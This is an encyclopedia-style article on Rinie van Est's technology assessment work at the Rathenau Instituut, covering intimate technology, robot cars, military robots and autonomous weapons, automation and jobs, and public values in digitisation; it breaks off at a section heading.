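# Rinie van Est on robots, artificial intelligence and human rights

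## Van Est's career and his approach to technology assessment

Rinie van Est (born 1964) is a Dutch physicist and political scientist who advises parliaments on what new technology may do to society. He works at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, the publicly funded Dutch institute for technology assessment, and he wrote most of his work there with colleagues. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's possible effects on society to inform political decisions and public debate. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) know van Est mainly for a 2017 report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which proposed two new human rights for an age of robots. By then he had spent some twenty years on the politics of other technologies, including wind turbines, gene sequencing and brain implants, and that work influenced the report.

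Van Est trained in applied physics at the technical university in Eindhoven and in political science in Amsterdam. He joined the Rathenau Instituut in 1997. His doctoral thesis, *Winds of Change* (1999), compared how politics, innovation and economics interacted in wind energy in California and Denmark. According to his Rathenau Instituut staff page, *Prof. Dr. ir. Rinie van Est*, he now coordinates research on subjects including AI, immersive technology, synthetic cells and the burial of radioactive waste. He has also spent one day a week at Eindhoven since 2000, and his Eindhoven University of Technology profile, *Rinie van Est*, adds that he has held the chair of Technology Assessment and Governance there since 2019. The professorship is unpaid and the Rathenau Instituut covers its cost, so the work he publishes as a professor is not funded separately from the institute.

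### How an assessment works

Technology assessment began in the United States, where Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because the executive branch knew far more about new technology than legislators did. Several European countries followed in the 1980s. According to *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* (van Est, Nentwich and colleagues, 2016), politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands saw disputes over technology as a problem between the state and the wider public, as well as between parliament and government, so they made public debate part of technology assessment. The definition that later became standard is a "scientific, interactive and communicative process" that helps the public and politicians form opinions.

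A parliament may order a study, as the European Parliament does through STOA, its panel for assessing science and technology, or a ministry may pay for one, but most Rathenau studies come out of the institute's own programme. The institute renews this programme every two years after a process of societal consultation, according to *The dutch Rathenau Instituut* by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessment bodies. The programme takes up about 80 per cent of the institute's plannable capacity, and the rest goes to outside requests and current events, according to the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut's *Evaluatie Rathenau Instituut 2017-2022* (2023), the latest of the external reviews that the Dutch education ministry orders roughly every five years. Choosing a topic is already a political act, so it matters that, as the same committee noted, even people close to the institute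 could not always tell how it settled on its priorities.

Once a topic is fixed, the researchers compare what promoters promise with what happens when people try to use the technology. In *Technology Assessment for sustainable development*, a set of slides for UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, van Est contrasts a "technological dream" with a "sociotechnical reality", meaning the machine together with the firms, users, rules and infrastructure it needs. His example is green hydrogen. The chemistry works, but Dutch projects stall because demand is uncertain, costs have risen, sustainable power is scarce and the national hydrogen network is late. In his scheme, researchers then examine the technology's social, legal, ethical and ecological effects, its contribution to sustainability, and who governs it and how well.

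During a project, the team interviews specialists, holds workshops and sometimes brings in citizens. The institute appoints an outside advisory committee where a project needs one. A colleague from outside the team, the chief scientist and the director all read the draft. The institute plans delivery from the start and specifies in each project plan what effect the study should have and on whom. Staff who keep up contacts with parliament make sure the result reaches the right members in time, as a report, a short "message to parliament", a technical briefing or a contribution to a round table. Between 2017 and 2022 the institute, with a staff of about sixty, published more than a hundred reports.

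Van Est and Frans Brom summed up their view of technology assessment in the title of a 2012 article, "Technology Assessment: Analytic and Democratic Practice". The analytic part produces knowledge about a technology, and the democratic part gives people outside the laboratory and the ministry a say in its future. They see even the American office, which did not consult the general public, as an attempt to strengthen representative democracy. Delvenne and Parotte cite the article in *TA and democratic theories* when they trace the field's rationale to deliberative democracy, the theory that decisions get their legitimacy from open argument among citizens.

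If that is right, technology assessment is one of the ways a society governs technology. The UNCTAD slides include the line "TA part of technology governance" and list parliamentary committees for digital affairs and a Dutch state secretary for digitisation as other parts of the same structure.

In *Thinking parliamentary technology assessment politically*, Van Est (2019) argues that democratic policy making is largely a matter of deciding what the problem is, and that people do this by exercising power, puzzling over scientific evidence, and participating and deliberating. These activities rest on ideals such as political equality and truth. He distinguishes seven levels of support that parliaments give to technology assessment, depending on whether members do the work themselves or leave it to specialists, and on how much room they allow for evidence and public deliberation. Politicians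 may honour the democratic ideals, ignore them or undermine them. He thinks political support for any kind of assessment is very unlikely where indifference or hostility to these ideals prevails.

This conclusion is a sober one for someone in his trade, because it makes technology assessment depend on a political culture that it cannot create. He is more hopeful about populism, and argues that assessment can connect with its democratic forms while resisting contempt for science. Delvenne and Parotte are warier. In *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, they warn against confusing the "democratic deficits" that van Est and Brom wrote about with the deficit that politicians now invoke when they demand radical change.

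### An early example: *Making Perfect Life*

STOA's bio-engineering project, which ran from 2009 to 2011, illustrates the method in full. Four institutes from the Netherlands, Austria and Germany carried it out. Van Est led the project, edited the final report with his colleague Dirk Stemerding, and co-wrote it with Stemerding and ten others.

*Making Perfect Life* (van Est, Stemerding and colleagues, 2012) starts from NBIC convergence, the growing interaction of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. It describes this convergence with two catchphrases from the economist W. Brian Arthur. The first, "biology is becoming technology", means that engineers increasingly treat living things as mechanisms whose parts they can measure, alter and rebuild. The mechanical view of life is old, but detailed knowledge of the machinery is new, as are the tools that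 nanotechnology and computing provide for intervening in it. Synthetic biologists, for example, rewrite a microbe's genes to make it produce a useful substance, and surgeons implant electrodes in the brain.

In the opposite trend, "technology is becoming biology", engineers borrow from organisms to build things that assemble or repair themselves, learn, or respond to people socially. Robots and AI are part of this trend. In 2012 the report called AI's achievements the most tangible in this area, though "still modest", and listed machine intelligence superior to humans among the speculative long-term visions. AI's achievements are no longer modest in 2026. The report's more durable point was that both trends blur distinctions people and laws rely on, such as living and non-living or human and machine.

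The team first surveyed four fields: engineering of the body, of the brain, of living artefacts and of intelligent artefacts. After a conference in the European Parliament in November 2010, it picked one pressing development from each field, held expert workshops, and presented a draft to members of the parliament in October 2011. For each case, it asked whether the new practice was similar enough to the one lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the existing rules. If it was, lawmakers could wait and see. If it might not be, they should monitor it, commission research and open a debate. If it clearly was not, and the effects would be large, they should start rewriting the rules.

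- **Reading whole genomes.** Piret Kukk and Bärbel Hüsing judged this different from older genetic research. Scientists were sharing genomes across borders and with companies, and increasingly linking them to health records, so the old promises of anonymity and narrow consent could not hold. They wanted the rules revised. About tests sold directly to consumers they were more cautious, since nobody knew how many people used them or whether they did harm.
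- **Devices that act on the brain.** Ira van Keulen and Mirjam Schuijff found the existing law adequate for implants. The trouble lay with neurofeedback, in which people learn to steer their own brain waves by watching them on a screen. Regulators had not settled whether this was a medical treatment, and a firm that sold nearly the same device for gaming escaped the medical rules altogether.
- **Computers that read their users.** Knud Böhle and colleagues studied systems that pick up bodily or brain signals and adapt to them. European data protection law dated from 1995 and assumed a few identifiable controllers of data, which no longer matched practice. The authors also wanted limits on how far automatic surveillance could run without human supervision.
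- **Standard parts for synthetic biology.** Markus Schmidt and Helge Torgersen thought the future of the field too uncertain to recommend any strategy. The report's concluding chapter nevertheless advised the European Commission to treat it as a possible radical change.

The general advice was to move "beyond bioethics to biopolitics". The authors considered ethics research and public debate useful, but said politicians also had to revise old rules or write new ones. They also observed that the Commission funded a good deal of ethical and social research on biotechnology and nanotechnology, while the directorate that funded most work on information technology and neural engineering had no standing programme for such research, only routine ethics reviews of individual projects.

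European law has since moved at least partly in the direction the report recommended. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, requires data protection by design. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 extended to brain stimulation equipment sold without a medical purpose, but not to neurofeedback equipment, which only records. Many others were pressing for such changes, so it would be an exaggeration to credit them to one study.

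The project has a gap by van Est's own democratic standard. Its annex lists 27 experts invited to workshops, including people from the drug company Roche and from Medtronic, which makes brain implants, but no lay citizens. Elected members discussed the results only after specialists had framed the questions.

### The quarrel over neutrality

Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden (2019) raise a wider objection of this sort in *Making the invisible visible*. Assessors judge whether a technology's effects are good or bad for society, so they need some standard of good and bad, yet they present themselves as neutral. Some of their values lie in the ambition itself, the belief that a more inclusive process yields better decisions. Others enter through the design of the exercise. Organisers commonly ask citizens about ethics and leave the facts to experts, so nobody invites the citizens to question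 how the experts selected them.

The authors also think that the discussion neglects the good life. In workshops with interested parties, participants end up talking about start-ups and regulation. Concerns that cannot be quantified, such as whether a food is still "natural", are classed as "soft" impacts and then forgotten. Organisers settle for finding out whether people will accept a technology, rather than whether it deserves acceptance. The authors argue that practitioners should show how participants negotiate the terms of a debate, open those terms to discussion, and examine the ideals behind their own procedures.

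Van Est accepts part of this criticism. In his 2019 paper, he asks assessors to acknowledge fully that their work is political. He concedes less about the good life. He dislikes the word "soft", because environmental damage was also given little weight until long political struggles put it on the agenda, and he points out that ethics has been part of the institute's work since the mid-1990s. He blames the missing debate on a persistent faith in technological progress. His later writing on intimate technology does discuss friendship, attention and care. The criticism applies more strongly to *Making Perfect Life*. It discusses human dignity and the boundaries of the human, but its final advice centres on whether old rules fit new practices, which doesn't settle whether a practice that fits the rules is a good idea.

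In the *Evaluation of the Rathenau Instituut 2012-2016* (2017), an outside committee praised the institute for its impartiality and for studies that make no recommendations, and urged it to keep leaving them out. The institute reasoned that a recommendation would force it to choose a side, so it sets out the full range of options instead. Yet the same document lists giving politicians recommendations, solicited or not, as something the institute's independence allows. *Making Perfect Life* has pages headed "recommendations", and a proposal for two new human rights is hard to see as anything but a recommendation. The praise therefore describes the institute's rule more accurately than its practice. It is also weakly supported, because the committee had no agreed criteria and relied heavily on the institute's account of itself.

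Six years later the Evaluatiecommissie Rathenau Instituut took a different view, writing that an independent institute can take a position as long as it is well argued and free of other interests. The committee reported that politicians sometimes found the institute's advice too vague to act on. The committee had ties to the institute. One member, the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, had edited a book with van Est in 2009, and the consultancy that supported the committee had also carried out the institute's own survey of its reputation.

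The committee's solution was to rely on public values, the values a society wants to protect when it adopts a technology, such as privacy, autonomy and equal treatment. It argued that because nearly everyone shares these values, the institute can use them to judge a technology without taking sides, provided it states them explicitly. This approach helps more when a technology threatens one value and serves none than when values conflict, as in genome research. Kukk and Hüsing found that the existing rules there were built on individual privacy and autonomy, while a growing number of experts wanted to give more weight to solidarity and the interests of the community.

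## Intimate technology and everyday robots, from the home to war

*Making Perfect Life* treated brain implants and emotion-reading computers as questions for specialists and lawmakers. Two years later, van Est presented much of the same material to the general public as lead author of *Intimate technology* (van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues, 2014), a first-person essay subtitled "The battle for our body and behaviour". The essay grew out of a blog on which the Rathenau Instituut had invited some 35 people, including a psychotherapist and a Philips researcher, to write about how close technology should come.

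Van Est calls a technology intimate when it is within us or close to us, comes between us, knows much about us, or behaves like us. Technology within us includes the cochlear implant, which gives deaf people partial hearing. Ottolien Tilanus, who received hers at age two, said in an interview for the essay that she can follow a conversation but is still deaf and needs sign language. Technology between us connects people, as social media do. Another example is a mattress for babies in incubators. When the baby is restless, sensors send a signal to a device around the parent's neck. When the parent lays a hand on the device, the mattress folds around the baby and warms up.

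Technology "about us" collects data on people. Nike's running shoes, for example, measure how joggers perform, and the joggers get training advice in exchange for data that Nike then owns. Technology "just like us" imitates living beings. One example is Paro, a furry robot seal that a hospital in the Dutch town of Hoorn kept on its geriatric ward. An activities counsellor there found that patients who stroked Paro began telling her about pets they had once had.

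### The battle and the rules

Van Est concludes from such examples that people have already become cyborgs, mixtures of human and machine. This is literally true of Tilanus but only figuratively true of someone who just owns a smartphone, and the essay shifts between the two senses with little warning. He makes a better argument by comparing the present with the Industrial Revolution, whose raw materials were things like coal and iron ore. Now the raw materials are people's bodies, conversations and whereabouts. Industrial societies needed more than 150 years to take environmental damage seriously, and he wants the debate about this second kind of extraction to start sooner.

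Drawing on his bloggers, Van Est names three powers that are fighting over people's bodies and behaviour: scientists who may be unable to resist building machines that dominate people, companies in search of quick profit, and the military with its intelligence services. Edward Snowden had just revealed how the American National Security Agency intercepted telephone and internet traffic, so the charge against the military and intelligence services sounded less extreme than it had in 2011, when a blogger first made it. Citizens and politicians are on the other side and are not in control. The same device can serve either side. An employee could use a stress meter to prove that the boss demands too much, and the boss could use it to find out exactly how much the employee can bear.

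*Struggle for our intimacy* (Rathenau Instituut, 2014), a short brief for politicians that van Est edited with Virgil Rerimassie, called for a single approach across all ministries, a national committee on fundamental rights, and education that equips citizens to debate technology. It also urged the Dutch government to put the subject on the European agenda and to reconsider ratifying the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, because biomedical techniques were moving from the clinic into daily life.

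Van Est addressed citizens under his own name in *A Survival Plan for the Wild Cyborg* (2014), an article for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. A wild cyborg uses technology but stays playful, stubborn and somewhat unpredictable. The article argues in seven theses that people should own their data, since without privacy they cannot act freely. They should know who is feeding them information and why, and van Est suggests that every app come with an information sheet like the leaflet in a box of medicine. They should be free to choose their own ambitions, including being ordinary. Loving, parenting, caring and killing must remain "the strict monopoly of real people". People should keep practising their social skills and guard their attention. They also have a right not to be measured, analysed or coached. In 2017, van Est and colleagues proposed this as the first of two human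 rights.

Early in the essay, Van Est states that a smart camera can tell from a woman's face whether she is fertile. In the epilogue he admits that no such camera exists, and calls the claim a "blatant lie" that he told to remind readers of their own powers of perception. This was a strange choice, since he also asks people to be careful about who informs them and why. It damages the essay's case because it makes a reader wonder whether the other gadgets he describes are real.

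### Can one concept cover all this?

Jan Vorstenbosch, one of the bloggers, considered "intimate technology" a contradiction in terms, because intimacy depends on trust and a device is a lifeless thing of screws and bolts. Van Est replies that the boundary is shifting. He may be right, but his categories are hard to keep apart. The essay puts software that reads emotions from faces under "technology between us" and discusses it again in the chapter on machines that resemble humans, though the software also collects data about us. An advertising psychologist told the essay's interviewer that smokers claimed to like an anti-smoking film while the software registered anger, sadness and disgust.

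"Intimate" also has several meanings here. An implant is physically close, a running shoe collects a lot of data about its wearer, and a robot seal invites affection. The implant needs safety testing, the shoe needs data protection, and the seal perhaps needs a rule that it may not replace a visitor. Zwart (2017), a philosopher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, suggests another word in *"Extimate" Technologies and Techno-Cultural Discontent*. He borrows "extimate" from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan to describe wearable and implantable gadgets that are part of a person's life yet foreign to it, and that help and intrude at once. The term suits Tilanus's account of her implant rather well, but it applies to fewer technologies than "intimate" does, since Zwart writes about devices on or in the body and not about robots.

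The broad concept of intimate technology is still useful as a reason to examine consumer electronics with some of the care that medicine receives. Van Est argues that a device can change how people think and treat each other without entering the body. Governments test drugs and implants thoroughly and debate the ethics of cloning, but they left computer glasses to the market because they saw them only as gadgets. The concept is a poor basis for a law, however, because it covers too much. The essay's list of increasingly lifelike machines includes a French cash dispenser that recognises Dutch bank cards and switches to Dutch.

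Google stopped selling its glasses to consumers in 2015, which made his example look weak for a while, but Meta has since sold millions of camera glasses.

### Robots outside the factory

Van Est had already studied the machines that behave like us in a separate project. *Overal robots* (Royakkers, Daemen and van Est, 2012), whose title means "robots everywhere", was a Dutch book about automation "from love to death". Lambèr Royakkers, an ethicist at Eindhoven, and van Est revised it drastically for an English edition, *Just Ordinary Robots* (Royakkers and van Est, 2016). It covers five types of robot: robots for the home, robots that help care for people, drones flown by police or private owners, robot cars, and military robots. The book defines a social robot as one that interacts and communicates with humans or other autonomous physical agents by following the "social behaviors and rules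 attached to its role". This definition includes robot cars and armed robots, because a robot car has the role of a driver and must follow the rules of the road, and an armed robot has the role of a soldier and must follow the laws of war.

*A Literature Review on New Robotics* (Royakkers and van Est, 2015), an open-access article, covers almost the same ground. Royakkers and van Est expected little of robots in the home, with good reason, since a laboratory robot at Berkeley took 25 minutes to fold one towel. They also did not expect households to buy robot vacuum cleaners in large numbers, because owners first had to hide cables and remove thick carpets, but tens of millions of households have bought one. On police robots, they wanted safety standards for drones and a political decision on whether police should use armed robots at all. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with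 explosives that they had mounted on a remote-controlled robot.

The hidden cables fit a larger argument in *Robotisation as Rationalisation* (van Est and Royakkers, 2016). Robots cope badly with disorder, so people first make an activity orderly enough for a machine to manage. Car makers, for example, broke craft work into simple repeated actions long before robots took those actions over. Robotising an activity can be humane. Since 2004 several Gulf states have used robot jockeys in camel races, in place of children whom traffickers had often kidnapped from poorer countries. But it can also strip an activity of what made it worth doing, which van Est and Royakkers fear could happen to care and sex. They ask how far people are willing to rearrange their lives to suit the machines.

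### The robot car

*Robotrevolutie vraagt om actie* (Rathenau Instituut, 2012), the institute's brief on the Dutch book, called the autonomous car a realistic prospect for 2030. In 2015, when Google and General Motors were predicting 2020, Royakkers and van Est kept to 2030. They expected cars to drive themselves on motorways first, and driverless cars to arrive as taxis that passengers would order by phone.

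They were right about the taxis. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. In 2026 Waymo and Chinese firms such as Baidu carry paying passengers in a number of cities, while such services are only beginning in Europe. Most private cars still need an attentive driver. Google's date was correct for part of Phoenix, and the authors' date may still prove correct, or too early, elsewhere.

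The institute's main worry was that autonomous cars would prevail over cooperative ones. In *Ready for the robot car* (Rathenau Instituut, 2014), an autonomous car finds its way with on-board sensors, while a cooperative car exchanges data with other cars and with the road. This lets cooperative cars follow each other closely in a platoon, which saves fuel and reduces congestion. Dutch policy and industry had backed cooperative cars, but these need many parties to act together, whereas a manufacturer can build an autonomous car alone. The full study, *Converging roads* (Timmer, Pel and colleagues, 2015), which van Est co-authored, therefore recommended combining the two designs. It said the government should require robot cars to communicate and should help write the international standards.

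That has largely not happened. Today's driverless taxis rely mainly on their own sensors and maps, and in 2019 the European Union's member states voted down a common standard for communication between vehicles. The institute was right about the commercial incentive, but a small country had little power to change it.

The institute's most restrictive proposal for drivers concerned intelligent speed assistance, which compares a car's speed with the local limit. It wanted policymakers to consider a compulsory version that forces drivers to obey the limit, and it said their usual objection, that the public would not accept this, was untrue. But three years later Royakkers and van Est wrote that public acceptance of this version was "quite low", though they still thought compulsion would be effective. Since July 2024 every new car in the European Union has had to have speed assistance, but drivers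 can override it or switch it off.

People who rely on driver assistance systems lose practice and attention, so the authors suggested adding these systems to the driving test. For fully autonomous cars, they thought the state might have to license the car instead of the driver and decide whether the manufacturer or the technology company pays after a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 similarly has the government authorise the vehicle and makes a company responsible for how it drives. The authors also wanted rules on who may use data from cars. They doubted that politicians would keep their promise never to use eCall, the automatic emergency call system, to track or fine drivers, because Amsterdam had installed cameras to catch polluting trucks and then used them to find people with unpaid fines.

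### Military robots

The operator of an armed drone may kill people thousands of kilometres away during the day and eat dinner with the family in the evening. One operator compared the work to a video game, and critics fear that distance makes killing easier. Others think it leads to calmer decisions. Van Est's essay points out that drone operators see more of their victims than a fighter pilot who drops a bomb from a great height. They may watch a man and his relatives for days and then see what the missile did. Brandon Bryant, who took part in missions that killed more than 1,600 people, found this "more intimate", developed post-traumatic stress, and felt that he had lost all respect for life. Two operators' accounts are weak evidence about a whole profession, but Bryant's suggests that seeing the victims does not reliably prevent indifference.

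Royakkers and van Est also argue that accurate weapons can lead to more deaths, because armies use them more often. They cite New America Foundation estimates for American drone strikes in Pakistan. From 2004 to 2007, nine strikes killed about 100 people, nine of them civilians. In 2010 alone, 118 strikes killed about 800 people, 46 of them civilians. The civilian share of deaths fell from 9 to about 6 per cent, while the number of civilian deaths rose about fivefold. Both sides of the argument can use these figures, and other organisations count far more civilian deaths.

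Military robots differ in how much the operator still decides. With a human in the loop, a person takes each decision to fire. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person monitors it and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself. In Van Est's account, armed forces were moving toward less human control, chiefly to save money, since one operator could then direct many machines. The US Air Force expected to be able to deploy fully autonomous combat aircraft by about 2050. In Ukraine, some simpler drones already complete the last stretch of an attack by themselves after jamming has cut the link to the operator.

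This matters because the laws of war require that someone can be held responsible for an unlawful killing, and a court cannot punish a machine. But the problem arises well before humans are removed from the decision. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, with US Army funding, designed an "ethical governor", software that would encode the laws of war as prohibitions and obligations and warn against or block an illegal attack. Mary Cummings, a researcher and former fighter pilot, objected that such a system gives operators a "moral buffer" because they can tell themselves that the machine decided. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, and those who feel they have little control go along more readily with harmful decisions. The authors conclude that it becomes hard to hold such an operator responsible, even though a person pressed the button.

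The British organisation Article 36 gave this concern a name in 2013 when it demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons. This means that a person must have real control over the critical decisions, not just a role in the procedure.

Arkin, by contrast, expects autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because the weapons feel no fear or desire for revenge. The review cites a survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half thought that civilians deserved respect, a third would allow torture to save a comrade, and a tenth admitted to having abused civilians. Abuse doubled after soldiers lost a comrade. The philosopher Bradley Strawser also argues that it is wrong to order a soldier to risk death for a task that a robot could do. His argument supports remote-controlled robots just as well, so it doesn't show that robots should be autonomous.

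Royakkers and van Est replied in 2015 that a weapon must tell fighters from civilians and weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. This often takes empathy and a grasp of the situation, which they did not expect from robots within a decade. That decade has passed, and their reply is weaker now because machines have become much better at interpreting images and situations. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, Arkin's reasoning would favour using them even if nobody could be held accountable for the remaining deaths. Van Est rejects this in his survival plan, arguing that a machine can never be accountable and that life-and-death decisions must therefore stay with people. He does not address the obvious objection that the law could hold the commander who sends the machine responsible for what it does.

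The authors have been proved right about proliferation, as cheap armed drones are now ordinary weapons for both states and rebel groups. They warned that armed robots are fairly cheap and easy to copy, that much of the technology is open source or has civilian uses, and that terrorists would ignore any treaty. They wanted export controls and licences for traders under the United Nations, but admitted that the United States and China had not joined the relevant arms control treaties.

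The publications differ in what they recommend on autonomous weapons. In 2012 the Rathenau Instituut asked the Dutch government to pursue an international ban soon. The 2015 article, in an academic journal, calls only for a broad international debate and common legal and ethical principles. The government did not adopt the ban. In 2015 its advisers on international affairs recommended meaningful human control, which became the Dutch position.

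Governments first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of experts has met since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block it. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of an agreement. No treaty in force bans or specifically regulates autonomous weapons.

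Armies now use AI to help choose targets. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

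Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, but said a human makes the final decision. If so, a human was in the loop, but whether that person had meaningful control depends on how much time they had to check the target.

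## Advice to Dutch politicians on work and public values

The Dutch parliament's interest in what people should leave to machines began with the labour market. In September 2014 Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, gave a speech in which he took seriously the possibility that robots would cause mass unemployment. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de vaste commissie voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015) confirms that the House of Representatives commissioned the Rathenau Instituut to study the subject. Van Est and his colleague Linda Kool edited the study, *Working on the robot society* (van Est and Kool, 2015). They and their co-authors, who included historians of technology, reviewed the literature and 82 media articles and interviewed experts.

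### Robots and jobs

Van Est and Kool found that researchers largely agreed that since the 1980s demand has grown for highly skilled work and, to a lesser extent, for low-skilled work, while jobs in the middle have come under pressure. Economists call this job polarisation. The usual explanation goes back to David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who in 2003 sorted tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or mental. Robots had long been taking over routine manual tasks. Computers then took over routine mental tasks such as bookkeeping, because a programmer can write down the rules. Managers and scientists do mental work with little repetition, and computers mostly make them more productive. Bricklayers and hairdressers do manual work that is still hard to automate.

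Employers often set rules for how a job is done before they automate it. Once a call centre has written a script for its staff, it can move the work to a cheaper country or give it to a computer. Van Est and Royakkers had described the same sequence in car factories.

Researchers agreed less about how far polarisation had gone. One group found it across Europe between 1993 and 2010, though it was fairly mild in the Netherlands. Enrique Fernández-Macías found it only in some countries and counted the Netherlands among the worst affected. In Scandinavia he saw workers moving to better jobs instead, and suggested that strong trade unions might be the reason.

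Van Est and Kool concluded that information technology had so far mainly benefited the highly skilled. When Norwegian companies got broadband, for example, wages rose for skilled employees and fell for the low-skilled. Job security had become more unequal too. More people worked on temporary contracts or for themselves, some through platforms such as Uber, and they had less protection than permanent staff.

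The forecasts were much less reliable. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation within a decade or two. The think tank Bruegel applied their method to Europe and estimated 49.5 per cent for the Netherlands. Van Est and Kool objected that these estimates cover only what machines may become able to do. Whether an employer buys the machine also depends on wages, the law and what people will accept, and the estimates leave out new jobs. The objection is good, but the editors' own introduction weakens it by presenting the Oxford figure as a prediction that computers will take over nearly half of all jobs.

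Economists used to agree that new technology creates enough jobs within a year or two to replace those it destroys, because higher productivity makes products cheaper and people spend the savings elsewhere. Since 2010 some well-known economists had begun to doubt this. Van Est and Kool left the question open and did not forecast the number of jobs, but they expected polarisation to continue, automation to reach every level of education, and inequality to grow.

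What they offered politicians was a slogan with a history. In 1979 a committee under the physicist Gerhart Rathenau, after whom the institute is named, had studied what microelectronics would do to society. Its report helped turn a worried debate about jobs into a programme for an "information society". Van Est and Kool hoped that "robot society" could do the same, and proposed three broad lines of policy:

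- **Innovation.** The state should invest early in infrastructure and knowledge, as it had once done with canals and railways, and help manufacturers and service companies work together.
- **Education.** Redundant workers need retraining. Schools should teach skills in which people differ from computers, such as creativity and communication, along with programming and learning how to learn.
- **Distribution of the gains.** More people should be able to earn a living in the digital economy. Platform workers need safeguards for their hours, income, training and privacy, and the state should consider regulating platforms that become monopolies.

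The authors admitted that they had not investigated whether any of this would work. They also gave unions almost no part in the plan, which is odd given the evidence from Scandinavia.

Later that year, Kool and van Est contributed to another study, by the Dutch government's scientific advisory council (WRR). WRR (2015) noted that robotisation was going more slowly than forecasters often claimed. It called for an "inclusive robot agenda", which would aim to make people more productive by having them work with robots, rather than to replace as many of them as possible. In 2024, the European Union adopted a directive that makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status and limits how far software may manage them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The Dutch study anticipated such rules, but many unions and politicians had campaigned for them, so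 there is little reason to credit it with influencing the directive.

Findings from 2026 on AI and employment differ. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI may therefore explain part of the decline elsewhere.

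None of the three found the mass unemployment that people feared in 2014, so van Est and Kool were right to distrust the headline figures. But they thought mainly about levels of education, and the Stanford and French results suggest that age matters too. This complicates their advice, because they wrote that the Dutch workforce moves into more skilled work mainly through young people entering the labour market, which would happen less if employers hire fewer beginners. They also expected that computers would remain very hard to program to solve unstructured problems or work with new information in the coming years, so people would do these tasks with a computer's help, but just over a decade later AI models do a good deal of both.

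### Seven public values

*Urgent Upgrade* also began with a request from parliament. In September 2014, a year after newspapers published Edward Snowden's documents, the Senate debated the intelligence services. Senator Arda Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a motion asking the government to have the Rathenau Instituut investigate whether the country needed a committee on the ethics of digitisation. Senators from five other parties signed the motion.

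*Urgent Upgrade* (Kool, Timmer and colleagues, 2017), which lists Van Est as the last of four authors, examined eight fields: robotics, the internet of things (everyday objects with an internet connection), biometrics, persuasive technology, digital platforms, virtual and augmented reality, big data with algorithms, and AI. It argued that they share a loop in which a device measures something in the physical world, software analyses the data, and the result immediately changes what the device does. A harmless example is a thermostat that learns when people come home and turns up the heating. *Urgent Upgrade* found seven groups of public values at risk.

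| Public value | An example from *Urgent Upgrade* |
|---|---|
| Privacy | A care robot can watch a patient around the clock, even in the bath. |
| Autonomy | Facebook influenced users' moods by changing the mix of posts they saw, without their knowledge. |
| Safety and security | A hacker showed that he could make a friend's insulin pump give a fatal dose. |
| Control over technology | One burnt-out smart lamp sent so many messages that it paralysed a house in Berlin. |
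| Human dignity | Patients may feel like objects when robots feed and lift them. |
| Equity and equality | Some software that American judges use to predict reoffending discriminates. |
| Balances of power | Amazon removed books by George Orwell from customers' e-readers. |

Privacy and security were the best protected values. Privacy had a regulator with growing powers, a new European regulation on the way, and public campaigns to make people more careful. For most of the other values, Kool and colleagues found that there was not yet proper oversight and that politicians mainly reacted to incidents.

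A privacy regulator can check whether a company may use someone's data, but in 2017 no Dutch supervisor had clear responsibility for protecting people's autonomy when devices steer their choices. Suppose a sensor measures that someone's cholesterol is too high, and the smart fridge replaces their favourite cheese with a low-fat one in the next order. The authors call this technological paternalism, because people have delegated to a machine the task of deciding for others what is good for them. A company can use the same technique for profit, for instance when a car directs its driver to the filling station that paid the most.

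Bodies with other tasks dealt with parts of the problem. In December 2017, for example, the appeal board of the Dutch advertising industry censured Google for claiming in a newspaper advertisement that users could stop it from remembering their searches. The board had no say over what Google did with the searches. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, but the ban probably would not cover the cheese example.

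Kool and colleagues advised against relying on a committee, since everyone else might then sit back and wait for it. They made five recommendations instead:

- Set up a working group of several ministries to develop a government vision and coordinate policy.
- Strengthen the supervisory bodies and have them agree on who is responsible for what.
- Conclude a "Digitisation Agreement" in which companies, government and civil society commit themselves to protecting public values.
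- Hold a national debate.
- Schedule regular debates in both houses of parliament.

### What the government did

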